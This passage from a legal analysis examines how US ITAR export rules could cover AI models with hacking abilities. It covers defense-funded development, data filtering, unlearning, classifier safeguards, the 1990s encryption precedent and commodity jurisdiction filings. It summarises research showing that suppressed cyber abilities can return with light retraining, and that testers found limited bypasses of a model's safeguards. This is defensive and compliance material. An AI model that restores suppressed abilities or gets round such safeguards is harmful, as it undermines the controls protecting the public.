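A model can also come under ITAR because of who funded it. Category XI(a)(7) covers "developmental electronic equipment or systems" that the Defense Department funds through a contract or other funding authorisation dated July 1, 2015 or later. The entry does not use the "specially designed" test, and even a scheduling tool could in principle fall under it.

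Commenters objected in 2014 that a product could end up under ITAR solely because of its funding. The Department of State replied that this was "precisely the intent", but said the entry does not apply when the Defense Department only services a contract for another agency and contributes no money. That exception matters for Product C because some intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, are part of the Defense Department and others, such as the CIA, are not.

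The entry does not control equipment that is in production, equipment that a commodity jurisdiction determination has placed under the EAR, or equipment that the contract identifies as "being developed for both civil and military applications". The last exclusion is the easiest for a developer to secure, since it takes one accurate sentence in the funding document. The developer has to negotiate that sentence before signing, because a later internal memo is not part of the contract.

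The sentence has a limited effect because, under the second note to the entry in the eCFR, these exclusions do not apply to defense articles that the list enumerates elsewhere. If Product C is an intelligence system under XI(b), a dual-use clause will not remove it from the list.

Whether a model is an "electronic system" is debatable. XI(a)(7) mentions equipment and systems but not software, whereas XI(b) lists software separately, so there is a fair argument that XI(a)(7) excludes a file of weights. But a model running on servers with tools and an interface probably counts as a system here, as it would under XI(b), and XI(d) might then cover the weights as directly related software. In 2014 the Department of State declined to add a separate entry for software used to develop or operate Category XI articles because it thought XI(d) already covered such software.

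These questions matter in practice because the Defense Department made agreements in 2025 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The department described OpenAI's award as an agreement to develop prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". "Enterprise" here appears to mean the department's own administration, so the phrase does not clearly identify a civil application. The full agreements, which are not known to be public, may contain a clearer statement.

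How XI(a)(7) affects such an agreement depends on what the department pays for. If it pays for user accounts on an existing commercial model, it is not funding the model's development. If it pays a company to build a new AI agent for military planners, the agent is plausibly a developmental electronic system unless an exclusion applies. The underlying commercial model should stay outside the entry if the company developed it with its own money. That argument is weaker if defense funds also pay for part of the underlying model's next training run, so the company should keep separate financial records for the agent and the model.

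Funding for openly published research is less of a concern. When the State Department adopted a similar entry for aircraft, it distinguished developmental products from fundamental research, which remains in the public domain even with government funding. Work that a frontier developer keeps secret for commercial reasons will rarely qualify as fundamental research.

### Keeping a government version apart

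A company that sells to both the public and an intelligence agency should assume that the agency's version may be controlled, and should keep the commercial version from depending on it. The company could start Product C from a frozen copy of its commercial model and pass improvements only from the commercial line to the government line.

Product C would need its own weights, fine-tuning data and code repository. Friling Law warns that training data reflecting the performance of listed military systems may itself be technical data, whatever the file type. If so, adding that data to the public model's training set would create an ITAR problem even if the company never copied any weights.

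Separate staff make the arrangement easier to prove. An engineer who tunes both Product C and Product A may reuse a controlled technique without noticing, or explain it to a colleague on a work visa. A small company that can't afford two teams could at least record who has access to the government repository and have someone review any code that leaves it.

Classified information should stay out of the commercial line. In a parallel entry for aircraft, the State Department kept the control on items in development that use classified information, but explained that this did not prejudge their status once they entered production. This offers Product C some relief because it strengthens the argument that the control ends with development, though it is unclear when a model that its developer keeps retraining has entered production.

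### Whether control spreads to the base model

ITAR has no provision that automatically controls a product because a controlled version was made from it. Under the integration rule, Product A could come under ITAR if the company copied Product C's controlled code into it, but making Product C from Product A's base model does not by itself affect the base model.

The government's treatment of ordinary components supports the same conclusion. In 2013 the Department of State explained that technical data for making an EAR-controlled item remains under the EAR even if the item is going into a defense article. By analogy, information on how to build a general model should not become ITAR technical data just because an agency's version contains that model.

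The base weights could still arguably be controlled, because technical data includes software "directly related" to a defense article and Product C could not work without the weights. But that reasoning would also make a commercial operating system technical data whenever a weapon ran on it. Two commenters on the 2013 rule similarly worried that military engine controls would reach data common to commercial engines, and the Department of State replied that the definition of technical data would prevent that.

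The base model is more exposed to ITAR control if the company changed it for the agency's benefit. Suppose the agency asks for millions of examples of intercepted communications in the base model's training data, and the company agrees because retraining later would cost more. The base model then has properties developed for an intelligence purpose. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, could cause a similar problem if the company used it to teach Product A Product C's specialised skills. It is unclear whether skills copied this way count as an integrated defense article, so a developer has little reason to take the risk.

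### How this applies to the three products

Product A should be the easiest to document because the company's plans, training data and marketing all concern the general public. Any hacking skill that came from ordinary programming data is hard to describe as developed for intelligence work.

Product B's records need more care. If it has the same weights as Product A and only the safeguards differ, the base model's records show where its abilities came from. The company should add a record of why it lifted the safeguards and which defenders it expected to serve. If the company also trained Product B to exploit flaws, it needs separate documents showing why defenders required that skill, for example to confirm that a flaw was real before patching it.

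Cyber evaluations are the records most likely to weaken the case that Product B falls outside ITAR. Safety teams often look for the strongest attack a model can carry out, because a weak test would understate the risk. A report that the model broke into a simulated company network shows that it can do so, but the test did not create that capability or show that anyone wanted it for spying. The report becomes more damaging if engineers used the score as a training target, or if the sales team sent it to an intelligence agency as proof of offensive strength. The company should record the safety purpose before testing begins and should not soften the results afterwards.

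Good records may confirm that ITAR applies to Product C. The contract is one of the documents that the regulation lists. If it is for a system that enters foreign phones and collects messages, a requirements document describing a "general research assistant" will not outweigh it. The records would support keeping Product C outside XI(b) if the contract were for help with staff rosters and the training data and tests matched, but the company would still have to address XI(a)(7) if the Defense Department paid for the work.

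## Removing or restricting cyber abilities in the product

Development records can show why a company built a model, but they do not make the model less capable. A company worried about ITAR can also change the product. It could keep hacking material out of the training data, train a finished model to lose its hacking skills, put filters around an unchanged model, or sell different versions to different customers.

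Making the model weaker helps most with the rule on equivalent performance, where a civil purpose is not enough on its own. A model that cannot break into a phone plainly does not perform like KARMA, the hacking system in the DarkMatter case. How much a design choice helps depends on whether it changes the item itself or only what customers can do with it.

| Design choice | What the developer changes | Does the item change? |
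|---|---|---|
| Leaving cyber material out of training | The data, before training starts | Yes, because the weights never acquire some of the ability |
| Removing ability after training | The weights of a finished model | Yes, but the ability may survive underneath |
| Filters and refusals | Mainly the software around the model | The weights stay the same or nearly so, though the complete product behaves differently |
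| Separate versions | The weights, the safeguards or both | Clearly, if the weights differ; arguably, if only the safeguards do |

### Why defenders need offensive skills

All of these choices also make the model less useful to defenders, who need many of the same skills as attackers. A bank that finds a suspicious flaw in its software wants to know whether an intruder could use it, and the surest way to find out is to write the input that triggers it. *CyberForge* (2026) describes training data for defenders that relies on such inputs. Its developers planted weaknesses in 80 real software projects and kept an example only if a "proof of vulnerability" worked on the altered program and failed on the clean one. Training on agents' attempts at these examples raised scores on a security benchmark by 3.3 to 14.7 percentage points, but an attacker could use much the same training.

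*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that good defence depends on offensive skill. This is probably right about finding and confirming flaws, but less convincing about the later stages of an attack. A hospital's security team, for example, rarely needs ransomware or a way to stay hidden on someone else's network.

There is also a measurable gap between finding a flaw and fully exploiting it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports a test in which the company gave its models known Firefox crashes and asked for working exploits. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and the older Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, although Opus 4.8 often got partway. Their scores were much closer on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a description, at 83.8% and 78.1%.

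The comparison shows that a model can be good at finding flaws and poor at turning them into weapons, which is roughly what a developer would want from Product A, the public assistant. But Opus 4.8 is a weaker model overall, so the comparison does not show that a developer can remove only the second ability from a strong model.

### Leaving cyber material out of training

A developer can filter its training data by finding and deleting text on unwanted subjects before training begins. The most thorough public test of this method comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to see whether filtering could keep them from learning facts related to biological weapons.

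They first checked every document against a list of suspect terms. In the stricter version, they deleted every document with two or more of those terms, about 8% of the main training set. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and they found no loss of unrelated abilities.

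The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text that had been removed, over 10,000 steps. The models resisted this far better than models that had received a safety treatment after ordinary training. The attack was still small, taking about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good data might be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing time, since the benchmark and datasets they used had cost more than $200,000 to make.

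That obstacle is probably lower for hacking than for biology, because a computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, and biology has no test that is as quick and inexpensive. A developer can therefore generate verified hacking examples automatically, as the CyberForge pipelines do.

Another weakness of filtering is that the model can still use information supplied in its prompt, which matters more for cyber than for biology. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. A coding agent can normally read the target's source code and often has a search tool, so a model that had never read about a class of attack could look it up and apply its general programming skill.

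Filtering may work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. The effect grew with model size. At the largest size they tested, a filtered model would need roughly 7,000 times as much computing power as an unfiltered one to reach the same level in medicine. Medicine is mostly a body of facts, though, and hacking is closer to a skill, so the figure may not carry over to hacking.

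It is feasible to find the cyber text in training data. *RedSage* (2026) trained a classifier to pick security writing out of a web collection of about 15 trillion tokens, and ended with about 13 million documents. The aim was to train a cybersecurity model, but a company could use the same kind of tool to remove such text. It is harder to know what else would be lost, because security advice appears throughout ordinary programming manuals, and a model that had never read about memory errors might write code full of them.

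Some evidence suggests that security training adds hacking ability that coding practice does not. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports that further training on coding had mixed effects on performance in hacking contests, from a substantial loss to a clear gain. Training one model on exploits raised its coverage of a list of exploitation abilities from 12.96% to 19.05%. A company could therefore leave exploit exercises out of Product A's later training and keep its coding exercises, which would cost much less than starting again with filtered data. However, the exploit training added only about six percentage points, so leaving it out may not reduce a frontier model's hacking ability much.

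Filtering the training data is the cleanest option for classification, because Product A would have its own weights and a reviewer could test them without any safeguards in place. The company has to decide before it trains the model, because it cannot filter the data afterward.

### Removing ability after training

"Unlearning" is the usual name for training a finished model to lose particular knowledge or abilities. The developer typically uses one set of examples to disrupt the model's handling of the unwanted subject and a second, harmless set to preserve its other abilities. This costs far less than training a new model, and the test scores can look excellent.

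*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports a method that cut a model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous cyber knowledge from 43.10% to 26.47%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's score on a general knowledge test moved by less than one point. But the method alters the model's internal activity as it runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone with the weights could run the model without the alteration. For export classification, the method is therefore closer to a filter than to removal.

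The test also measures danger only roughly. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) examined 128 of the test's cyber questions and judged that 20 tested nothing dangerous, such as which command changes a file's permissions. The paper's model scored 58% before unlearning. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, it would score about 30%, so a lower score would suggest that unlearning had also damaged ordinary computing knowledge.

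Methods that change the weights often fail when someone retrains the model. In the biology experiments in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a standard method reduced a model's accuracy on hazardous questions to 26%, but retraining on 60 examples brought it back to 63%. With a sturdier variant, accuracy after the same retraining was 36%. This is a real improvement, though 60 examples is a very light attack. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) examined several well-known unlearning methods, also in biology, and found that none could prevent relearning once the attacker had tried enough training settings.

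The person retraining the model need not be hostile. O'Brien and colleagues found that one leading method quickly stopped working after they trained a model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, so a customer who adapts Product A to its own paperwork might unintentionally restore some hacking ability.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that nobody can yet certify that knowledge has been removed from a deployed model and not just hidden. If a company's own tests show that a short course of retraining restores the ability, it should tell DDTC that it has suppressed the ability and give the test results, because saying "removed" would be close to a misstatement.

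Anthropic has tried something similar on a commercial model. According to ITPro, a technology news site, the company said that while training Opus 4.7 it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber abilities. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model's cyber skill similar to Opus 4.6's, although its general ability was ahead. This could reflect partial success in reducing cyber abilities, or training that emphasised other things.

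### Filters around an unchanged model

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, are the clearest example of relying on safeguards. The two models have the same weights, but only Fable 5, the public version, has the full set of cyber safeguards.

Fable 5's safeguards work in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads Fable 5's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. When it is, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces. Anthropic reported in its launch post that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

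In one test, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to exploit flaws in the engine behind Google's Chrome browser, taking an average of 27 turns to do so. Outside testers found some ways around the safeguards for limited tasks, but as of June 30 nobody had found a general method. Anthropic says complete robustness is probably impossible.

These restrictions hinder legitimate users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks ambiguous requests, such as finding vulnerabilities, and many that are probably harmless, to catch dangerous ones more reliably. After a reported bypass in June, it added a classifier that flags routine coding and debugging even more often.

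Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. This training changes the weights, but it mainly teaches the model when to decline and leaves the skill in place. It therefore has the same legal weakness as a filter, since restricting the use of an item, as a trigger lock does with a rifle, does not take it off the Munitions List.

The comparison with a rifle does not quite fit Product A, because the closest entry, XI(b) on intelligence software, depends on what the software was designed for. A company that spends heavily on safeguards to stop its assistant from hacking has good evidence that it did not design the assistant for espionage, even if the safeguards do little to change the model's capability.

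### What shared weights mean for classification

Products A and B could count as one item or two for classification. If the item is the file of weights, there is only one, and it cannot be both on and off the list. If the item is the complete system that the company operates, including its filters, there are two, and Product A does much less than Product B.

The system view fits how customers use a hosted product, and ITAR defines a system by what its parts do together. The view is no longer persuasive once the weights leave the company's servers, because whoever receives them can remove the filters. It also doesn't settle how to treat the weights the company itself holds, which have the full ability whichever product they are used in.

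Treating the weights as one item can help Product B. Release (b)(3) of the "specially designed" test depends on equivalence to an item in an unlisted product, and an identical file is the clearest case of equivalence. If Product A is unlisted, and if the releases apply to intelligence software at all, the company can argue that Product B runs on an ordinary commercial component.

The same link could hurt Product A. If DDTC decided that Product B performs like a listed hacking system because of what its weights can do, the weights would probably be controlled software, and Product A would contain them. A public assistant with hundreds of millions of users could then come under ITAR because of a version sold to a few dozen banks. The risk is much smaller if DDTC objects only to something separate from the weights, such as a tool that extracts data from phones.

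In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order that covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, treating the public version no more leniently. The order was made under different rules from ITAR, but it suggests that officials may focus on the underlying model rather than its safeguards.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model, with Mythos available to organisations that pass verification. At the June launch, Anthropic also planned a version for biologists with the biology safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. Using one model makes commercial sense because training separate weights for each group would be very expensive, whereas Anthropic can change the safeguards within days.

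### The 40-bit encryption precedent

American software companies faced a similar problem in the 1990s. The Munitions List then covered most software that could keep data secret, including products that companies sold freely to the American public. Software with a civil purpose was still covered, because the entry classified software by what it did.

In 1992 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, negotiated a compromise with the government. If a mass-market program used one of two approved encryption methods with keys of no more than 40 bits, the State Department would review it in as little as seven working days and normally transfer it to the Commerce Department, whose controls were lighter. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all.

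Companies responded by making two versions. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and exported one with 40-bit keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, broke a message encrypted by the export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Lotus instead gave foreign customers of its Notes software 64-bit keys but made 24 of the bits available to the US National Security Agency, so the agency had to find only the other 40.

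The government made the larger change in November 1996, when President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026 and ordered the transfer of most commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control list. Encryption designed or modified for military or intelligence use stayed on the Munitions List. Under Commerce's rules, which took effect on December 30, companies could export 40-bit mass-market products with few restrictions after one review. They could also export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys.

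Commerce loosened the rules in steps. In 1997 it let Netscape and Microsoft export browsers that switched to 128-bit encryption only when they connected to approved banks. It dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products at the end of 1998, and in January 2000 it let companies export retail encryption of any key length to most foreign markets after a review. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the weak export-grade keys, and that attackers could exploit this.

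It is encouraging for a model developer that the State Department treated two versions of one program differently because one was weaker, even though the weakness was not always permanent. A free program called Fortify later restored full-strength encryption to exported copies of Netscape. The bank browsers are an even closer match for Products A and B, since the exported program contained the strong encryption but used it only for approved partners. However, they came after the transfer, so they are evidence of what Commerce would accept, but not much evidence about the Munitions List.

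### Why hacking ability has no 40-bit line

The comparison with encryption is weakest on measurement. Key length is a number in the program that anyone can check. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work as a 40-bit one. Companies and officials argued about what the key-length limit should be, but they did not have to argue about whether a product exceeded it.

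A model's measured hacking ability depends on the test. A rule based on CyberGym would put Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 close together, while one based on the Firefox test would put them far apart. The UK AI Security Institute's results, included in Anthropic's system card, are also hard to turn into a ranking. Mythos 5 did as well as its predecessor, Mythos Preview, on a simulated company network, but failed on a simulated industrial system that Mythos Preview had beaten in three of ten attempts.

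Scores also depend on how the test is run. On the Chrome test, Mythos 5 did slightly better when the testing software prompted it to keep trying. Multiple-choice tests are easier to standardise but easier to game. In the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, choosing the longest answer picked the correct one 46% of the time.

Companies' own thresholds do not settle how capable a model must be before ITAR should apply. Anthropic sorts cyber risk into two tiers and put Mythos 5 in the lower one, while calling it the strongest cyber model it had ever tested. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have also proposed a scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses, but it does not set a capability threshold for ITAR either.

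Officials would also have good reason to demand stronger proof that a hacking ability has been removed than they ever required for browser encryption. Weak encryption served the government's purpose if most foreign users left it unchanged, because their messages stayed readable. It mattered little that a few people installed Fortify. With hacking, officials worry most about the few determined people who restore a suppressed ability.

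A developer therefore cannot weaken its model to some published level and expect to be outside ITAR. The State Department could agree on a level with industry, as it did in 1992, or write one into the list, but as of December 2026 it is not known to have done either.

### Choices for Products A and B

Product A's civil purpose already puts it in a strong position. Filters like Fable 5's add evidence of that purpose and reduce misuse, and most users will seldom notice them. Filtering the training data would cost a lot and improve the legal position only modestly while the company keeps the weights on its own servers. It makes more sense if the company plans to release the weights, or if the State Department starts drafting an entry based on hacking performance.

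Product B needs its offensive skills to be valuable to defenders. The company could still keep safeguards against tasks its customers do not need, such as writing ransomware or hiding on a network. Those safeguards would make the product less like a covert hacking system such as KARMA, and would barely affect a bank that wants to find and patch its own flaws.

If the company thinks a ruling against Product B is a serious possibility, it should consider giving the products separate weights, as it would for Product C. It could do the exploit training only on a copy of Product A and sell that copy as Product B. A ruling against the copy should not then apply to the original. But the company would have to test and maintain two models, and it could no longer argue that Product B runs on the same component as a public product. For a small group of customers, these drawbacks may outweigh the reduction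 in risk, so the company would probably first want to know how DDTC sees the model.

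## Asking the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction determination

A company can ask DDTC for a commodity jurisdiction determination, the formal ruling on whether ITAR or the EAR apply to its model. American companies don't need one for every product and normally classify their own products by working through the Munitions List. In 2026 the State Department's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submission*, part of a filing to renew the request form, estimated only about 300 requests a year.

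A company that doubts which rules apply can probably decide for itself rather than request a determination. The same filing describes a request as optional for companies "unless they have doubt", which could suggest that a doubtful company must ask. But eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction* states only that the procedure "is used" when doubt exists, and the State Department's *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2026) lists the obligation to respond as "Voluntary". A company that decides wrongly bears the consequences, and even an honest mistake can lead to a large civil penalty.

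For Product A, the public assistant, a careful written analysis is probably enough. Product B, the version for vetted defenders, is in doubt because DDTC might find that it performs like a listed hacking system. If Product C enters foreign phones for an intelligence agency, there is little reason to request a determination, and the company would do better to register and plan for licences. If Product C only helps with staff rosters but the Defense Department paid for it, a determination could be worth requesting to get it out of Category XI(a)(7), the entry for defense-funded electronics.

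Only the State Department can decide jurisdiction, as the lawyer Dave Glynn (2024) reminded companies in *Commodity Jurisdiction*, a training presentation for exporters. A company may be tempted to ask the Commerce Department instead because, according to CustomsMobile's *Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions*, it answers requests to classify an item under its own rules within 14 days. But if Commerce assigned Product B to one of its entries, DDTC could still conclude that the product belonged on the Munitions List.

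### What the company files

The company submits Form DS-4076 through DDTC's online system, with a cover letter summarising the request. The manufacturer normally files, because it knows the product's history. Any other applicant generally needs the manufacturer's written authorisation or an explanation of why that authorisation is unavailable, so a company reselling another developer's model should get the authorisation early. DDTC may return an incomplete request without ruling on it.

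The State Department's *Instructions for Preparing and Submitting Form DS-4076* show that the form was written with conventional software in mind. An applicant must give the programming language, the operating system and the percentages of high-level code and machine code, and attach a flowchart of the software's architecture. The applicant must also state whether the algorithms and the data are in different parts of the software, and whether they can be separated. These last questions are awkward to answer for a language model, because the program that runs the model is separate from the weights, but nobody can identify a module within the weights that contains the hacking skill.

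Other fields require the company to describe any military or intelligence applications and any "surveillance or intelligence gathering capability". For Product B, it should describe what the model can do with its safeguards off as well as what customers may ask of it. The company must also say whether comparable software is available elsewhere. A rival's public model with similar abilities would be useful evidence, but it would not take a listed item off the list.

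Four questions about development closely follow the exclusions from the "specially designed" test. The company has to say whether it developed the product knowing it would be used with a particular item, a type of item, a listed defense article or an unlisted product. Its development records are the natural evidence for its answers.

If a US agency funded the work, the company must also state on the form the agency's share of the funding and the contract dates, and attach the contract or statement of work. It must list military and civil sales over the past five years by buyer, country, end use and date. A company with millions of subscribers would presumably summarise its civil sales and list its military customers individually.

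Finally, the company explains why it is asking and can propose a classification with its reasons. Glynn advises applicants to tell the product's "biography" and to write for both engineers and regulators. This is good advice for a model because some reviewers may know the Munitions List thoroughly but not how models are trained. The State Department estimates that the form takes four hours on average, which seems very low for a frontier model.

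The form must not contain classified information. If a government laboratory gave the company classified results about Product B's hacking ability, the company should indicate that it has relevant classified material and wait for DDTC's analyst to explain how to send it.

### The certificate and the penalties for misstatement

The person who signs the form certifies that the information is accurate and complete, and that the company has not knowingly left out anything that could affect the outcome. If the company reports that Product B finds flaws in banking software but omits an internal test in which the product took over a simulated company network, the certification would be false even if every statement on the form were true.

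Glynn warns that statements in these requests can lead to criminal liability. Under the general false statements law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, it is a crime to knowingly and wilfully lie to a federal agency about a material fact, or to conceal one by a trick or scheme. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison. The Arms Export Control Act has heavier penalties for misstatements in certain filings, but a voluntary request for a ruling does not fit easily among them. A company that exported a controlled model relying on a misleading request could still face the Act's penalties for the exports.

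An evaluation may also reveal a new ability after the company has filed. The company would be prudent to tell the analyst handling the case, because a ruling based on an outdated description would be a weak defence later.

### Deciding what to ask about

A favourable ruling protects only the item the company described. The form requires a model and version number, or a version date if the software has no number, so the company has to identify a particular release. The company also has to choose how much of the product around the weights to include. DDTC is not known to have publicly ruled on any of the descriptions below for a frontier model, so the effects listed in the table are inferences from how the procedure works.

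| Item described | What a favourable ruling should cover | What it might leave open |
|---|---|---|
| One file of weights, tested without safeguards | The model's full ability, wherever the company uses that file unchanged | Hacking tools and other software added around it |
| The weights with a fixed set of safeguards | The product that customers normally receive | The same weights with the safeguards off |
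| A hosted service | The service as the company runs it | A copy of the weights installed on a customer's servers |
| An agent product | The model with the listed tools and permissions | New tools, such as one that extracts data from phones |

A request covering the bare weights would have DDTC assess the model's strongest abilities, so an unfavourable ruling is more likely, but a favourable one would still apply after most changes to the safeguards. A request limited to Product A with its filters on should be easier to win, but the ruling would be much less useful because the company also holds the weights without the filters and uses them in Product B.

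The company should describe its tests carefully whichever item it chooses, because reviewers would learn very little from a success rate alone. Glynn defines performance capability, one of the factors DDTC weighs, as a measure of how effectively a product performs its function "in a given environment". A model's environment includes the tools it can use, how long it may work and whether it can see the target's source code.

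### Who reviews the request, and how long it takes

DDTC rules after consulting the Defense and Commerce Departments, other agencies and, where appropriate, industry. Under section 120.12 of ITAR (eCFR, *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests*), it weighs the product's form, fit, function and performance, together with the history that the applicant supplies. For Category XXI, the list's residual category, it instead considers function and performance, and how other countries control similar items. A developer worried about Category XXI could therefore help its case by showing that American allies do not control comparable models, if that is true.

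DDTC must give a preliminary response within 10 working days of receiving a complete request. If it has not ruled after 45 days, the applicant may write to the director of DDTC's policy office and ask for expedited processing. DDTC is not required to rule by then, and the product does not move to the EAR if DDTC stays silent.

Official figures for processing times are old. DDTC reported a median of 106 days for the first half of 2007, against a goal of 60 days, and later said that electronic filing had helped reduce times significantly. In March 2024, Glynn gave a typical range of 45 to 55 business days. *DDTC Launches License Statistics Tracker* (Miller, 2025) reported that the public tracker launched in July 2025 covers export licences. DDTC is not known to publish a current average for commodity jurisdiction requests. Three staff members support the whole process, so a novel request about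 a frontier model could easily take longer than one about an aircraft part.

Suppose the company files on January 4, 2027, for a version of Product B that it plans to replace four months later.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 4 | The company files a complete request |
| January 19 | DDTC's preliminary response is due |
| February 18 | The company may ask for expedited processing |
| March 10 to 24 | DDTC rules, at the pace Glynn described |
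| April 27 | DDTC rules, if the case takes 113 days |
| May 4 | The company releases the next version |

At Glynn's pace, the company would get a ruling six to eight weeks before its current model became obsolete. Keysight Technologies' software case took 113 days, and at that pace the ruling would arrive only a week before the model became obsolete. With a three-month model cycle, a ruling that took 113 days would arrive too late.

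The company can improve its position by filing before release. The form has a field for the product's stage of development, so the product need not be on sale yet. The company could freeze the weights, file, and use the waiting period for safety tests and a launch limited to US persons. But AI companies often finish a model only weeks before they want to sell it, and a ruling on an earlier checkpoint would be less secure if later training improved the model's hacking ability.

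### When a changed model needs a new request

Section 120.12 doesn't specify how much a product may change before a ruling on it stops applying. The sensible test is whether the change affects something DDTC relied on in making the ruling. A new billing system or a correction to the user interface should not matter. A new request is probably needed for new weights that exploit flaws far more reliably, or for a new tool that collects data from remote devices. Removing safeguards matters if the company described them as part of the item.

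A change of purpose can matter even if test scores stay the same. If an intelligence agency pays the company to adapt Product B for foreign surveillance, the original account of the product's development no longer accurately describes the adapted version.

Some updates are harder to judge. Suppose a new version is better at programming and, as a side effect, passes 30% of a set of exploit tests instead of 25%. The company could reasonably record why it thinks the ruling still applies, and continue. After several such updates, though, the model might pass 60%. The company should therefore compare each version with the one DDTC reviewed, not just with its predecessor.

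A company could try to avoid repeated requests by asking for one ruling that covers all versions of a model that share a purpose and score below stated limits on named tests. DDTC is not known to have publicly accepted such a description for a model, so the company would need the ruling to state those limits clearly before relying on them.

### Appeals and reconsideration

A company that disagrees with a ruling can appeal to the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Defense Trade Controls, who must answer in writing within 30 days of receiving the appeal. The company can then appeal to the Assistant Secretary of State for Political-Military Affairs, but section 120.12 sets no time limit for that official's answer. Both officials work in the department that made the ruling, and the company has little prospect of taking the question to court.

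The company can also resubmit the form with new information, or ask the department to redesignate an item on the list. Redesignation is slower because the department must notify Congress at least 30 days before it removes anything from the list. For a model with a short commercial life, building a different version may be quicker than changing the old one's status.

### The Keysight case

Keysight Technologies, an American maker of electronic test equipment, sold a program called Signal Studio for Multi-Emitter Scenario Generation. The program simulated the signals of an electronic warfare scenario so that engineers could test radar equipment against them. Keysight classified it as EAR99, the EAR's label for unlisted items, which often need no licence.

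On November 9, 2017, DDTC's policy office told Keysight the program might fall under ITAR and recommended a formal request. Keysight filed one on January 4, 2018. It still believed its own classification was right, and between January 9 and April 18 it exported the program eight more times, to China, Russia, Japan, Israel and Canada, according to Torres Law's *Noteworthy ITAR Enforcement Actions in 2021* (2022).

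DDTC ruled on April 27 that the program was on the Munitions List. It relied on Category XI(d), because the program was directly related to electronic warfare test sets that Category XI(a)(11) controls. Keysight then stopped its unlicensed exports and disclosed the earlier ones to DDTC, in outline in May and in full in July.

Keysight also appealed the ruling. Torres Law dates the appeal to April 30, while Miller & Chevalier's *Lessons for Exporters from DDTC's ITAR Consent Agreement with Keysight Technologies* dates it to August. DDTC upheld the ruling in January 2019, so the appeal took months whichever date is right.

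DDTC alleged 24 violations between December 2015 and April 2018, involving 17 countries. Thirteen concerned China and two concerned Russia, and the government concluded that the exports to those two countries had harmed national security. Sixteen of the 24 exports took place before Keysight filed its request. The ruling applied to these earlier exports too, because DDTC treated the program as having been a defense article all along.

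Keysight settled in August 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations. It agreed to a penalty of $6.6 million; the maximum was about $28.7 million. DDTC suspended $2.5 million of the penalty on condition that the company spend it on compliance. Keysight also had to appoint a special compliance officer, undergo at least one audit and review the classification of all its products within 12 months. DDTC gave the company credit for cooperating, improving its compliance and agreeing to extend the time limit for enforcement.

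The ruling placed Keysight's program under ITAR because of its relationship to controlled test equipment, even though the program did not jam a radar or attack anything. Miller & Chevalier point out that most ITAR-controlled software is covered by the phrase "directly related", which ITAR does not define. This matters to AI developers because software for testing or operating a controlled hacking system could come under ITAR in the same way, even if the software cannot hack anything itself.

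### Exporting while the request is pending

The State Department's instructions for the request form allow a company to export its product during the review, but strongly encourage it to treat the product as subject to ITAR and obtain any required licences. Miller & Chevalier describe this as "should" rather than "must", and note that DDTC's website gave a stricter instruction until 2018.

The permission gives little protection, because it does not excuse the exports if DDTC later rules that the product is a defense article. DDTC charged Keysight for the eight exports and counted as aggravating factors both the company's decision to continue and the fact that the government had raised the problem first. Keysight took a risk by continuing, since DDTC had already expressed doubt and would itself decide the outcome. Keysight tells its customers that it now treats selected products as ITAR-controlled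 while their requests are pending.

For Product B, the safest course is to get the ruling before any foreign sale. If the product already has foreign customers, the company could suspend their access during the review. Cutting off only customers in China and Russia would avoid repeating the most serious part of the Keysight case, but an unlicensed export to the Netherlands would still be a violation if ITAR applied to the product.

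Product A is a much harder case, because treating a public assistant as ITAR-controlled for two to four months would shut out most of its foreign users. A company with a strong case that the EAR apply might reasonably keep serving them, since a ruling in its favor would also remove any ITAR problem with its past exports. It should decide this before it files, and support the decision with a written legal analysis. Continuing is much harder to defend if DDTC has already questioned the product, as it did with Keysight's program.

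### Whether to ask

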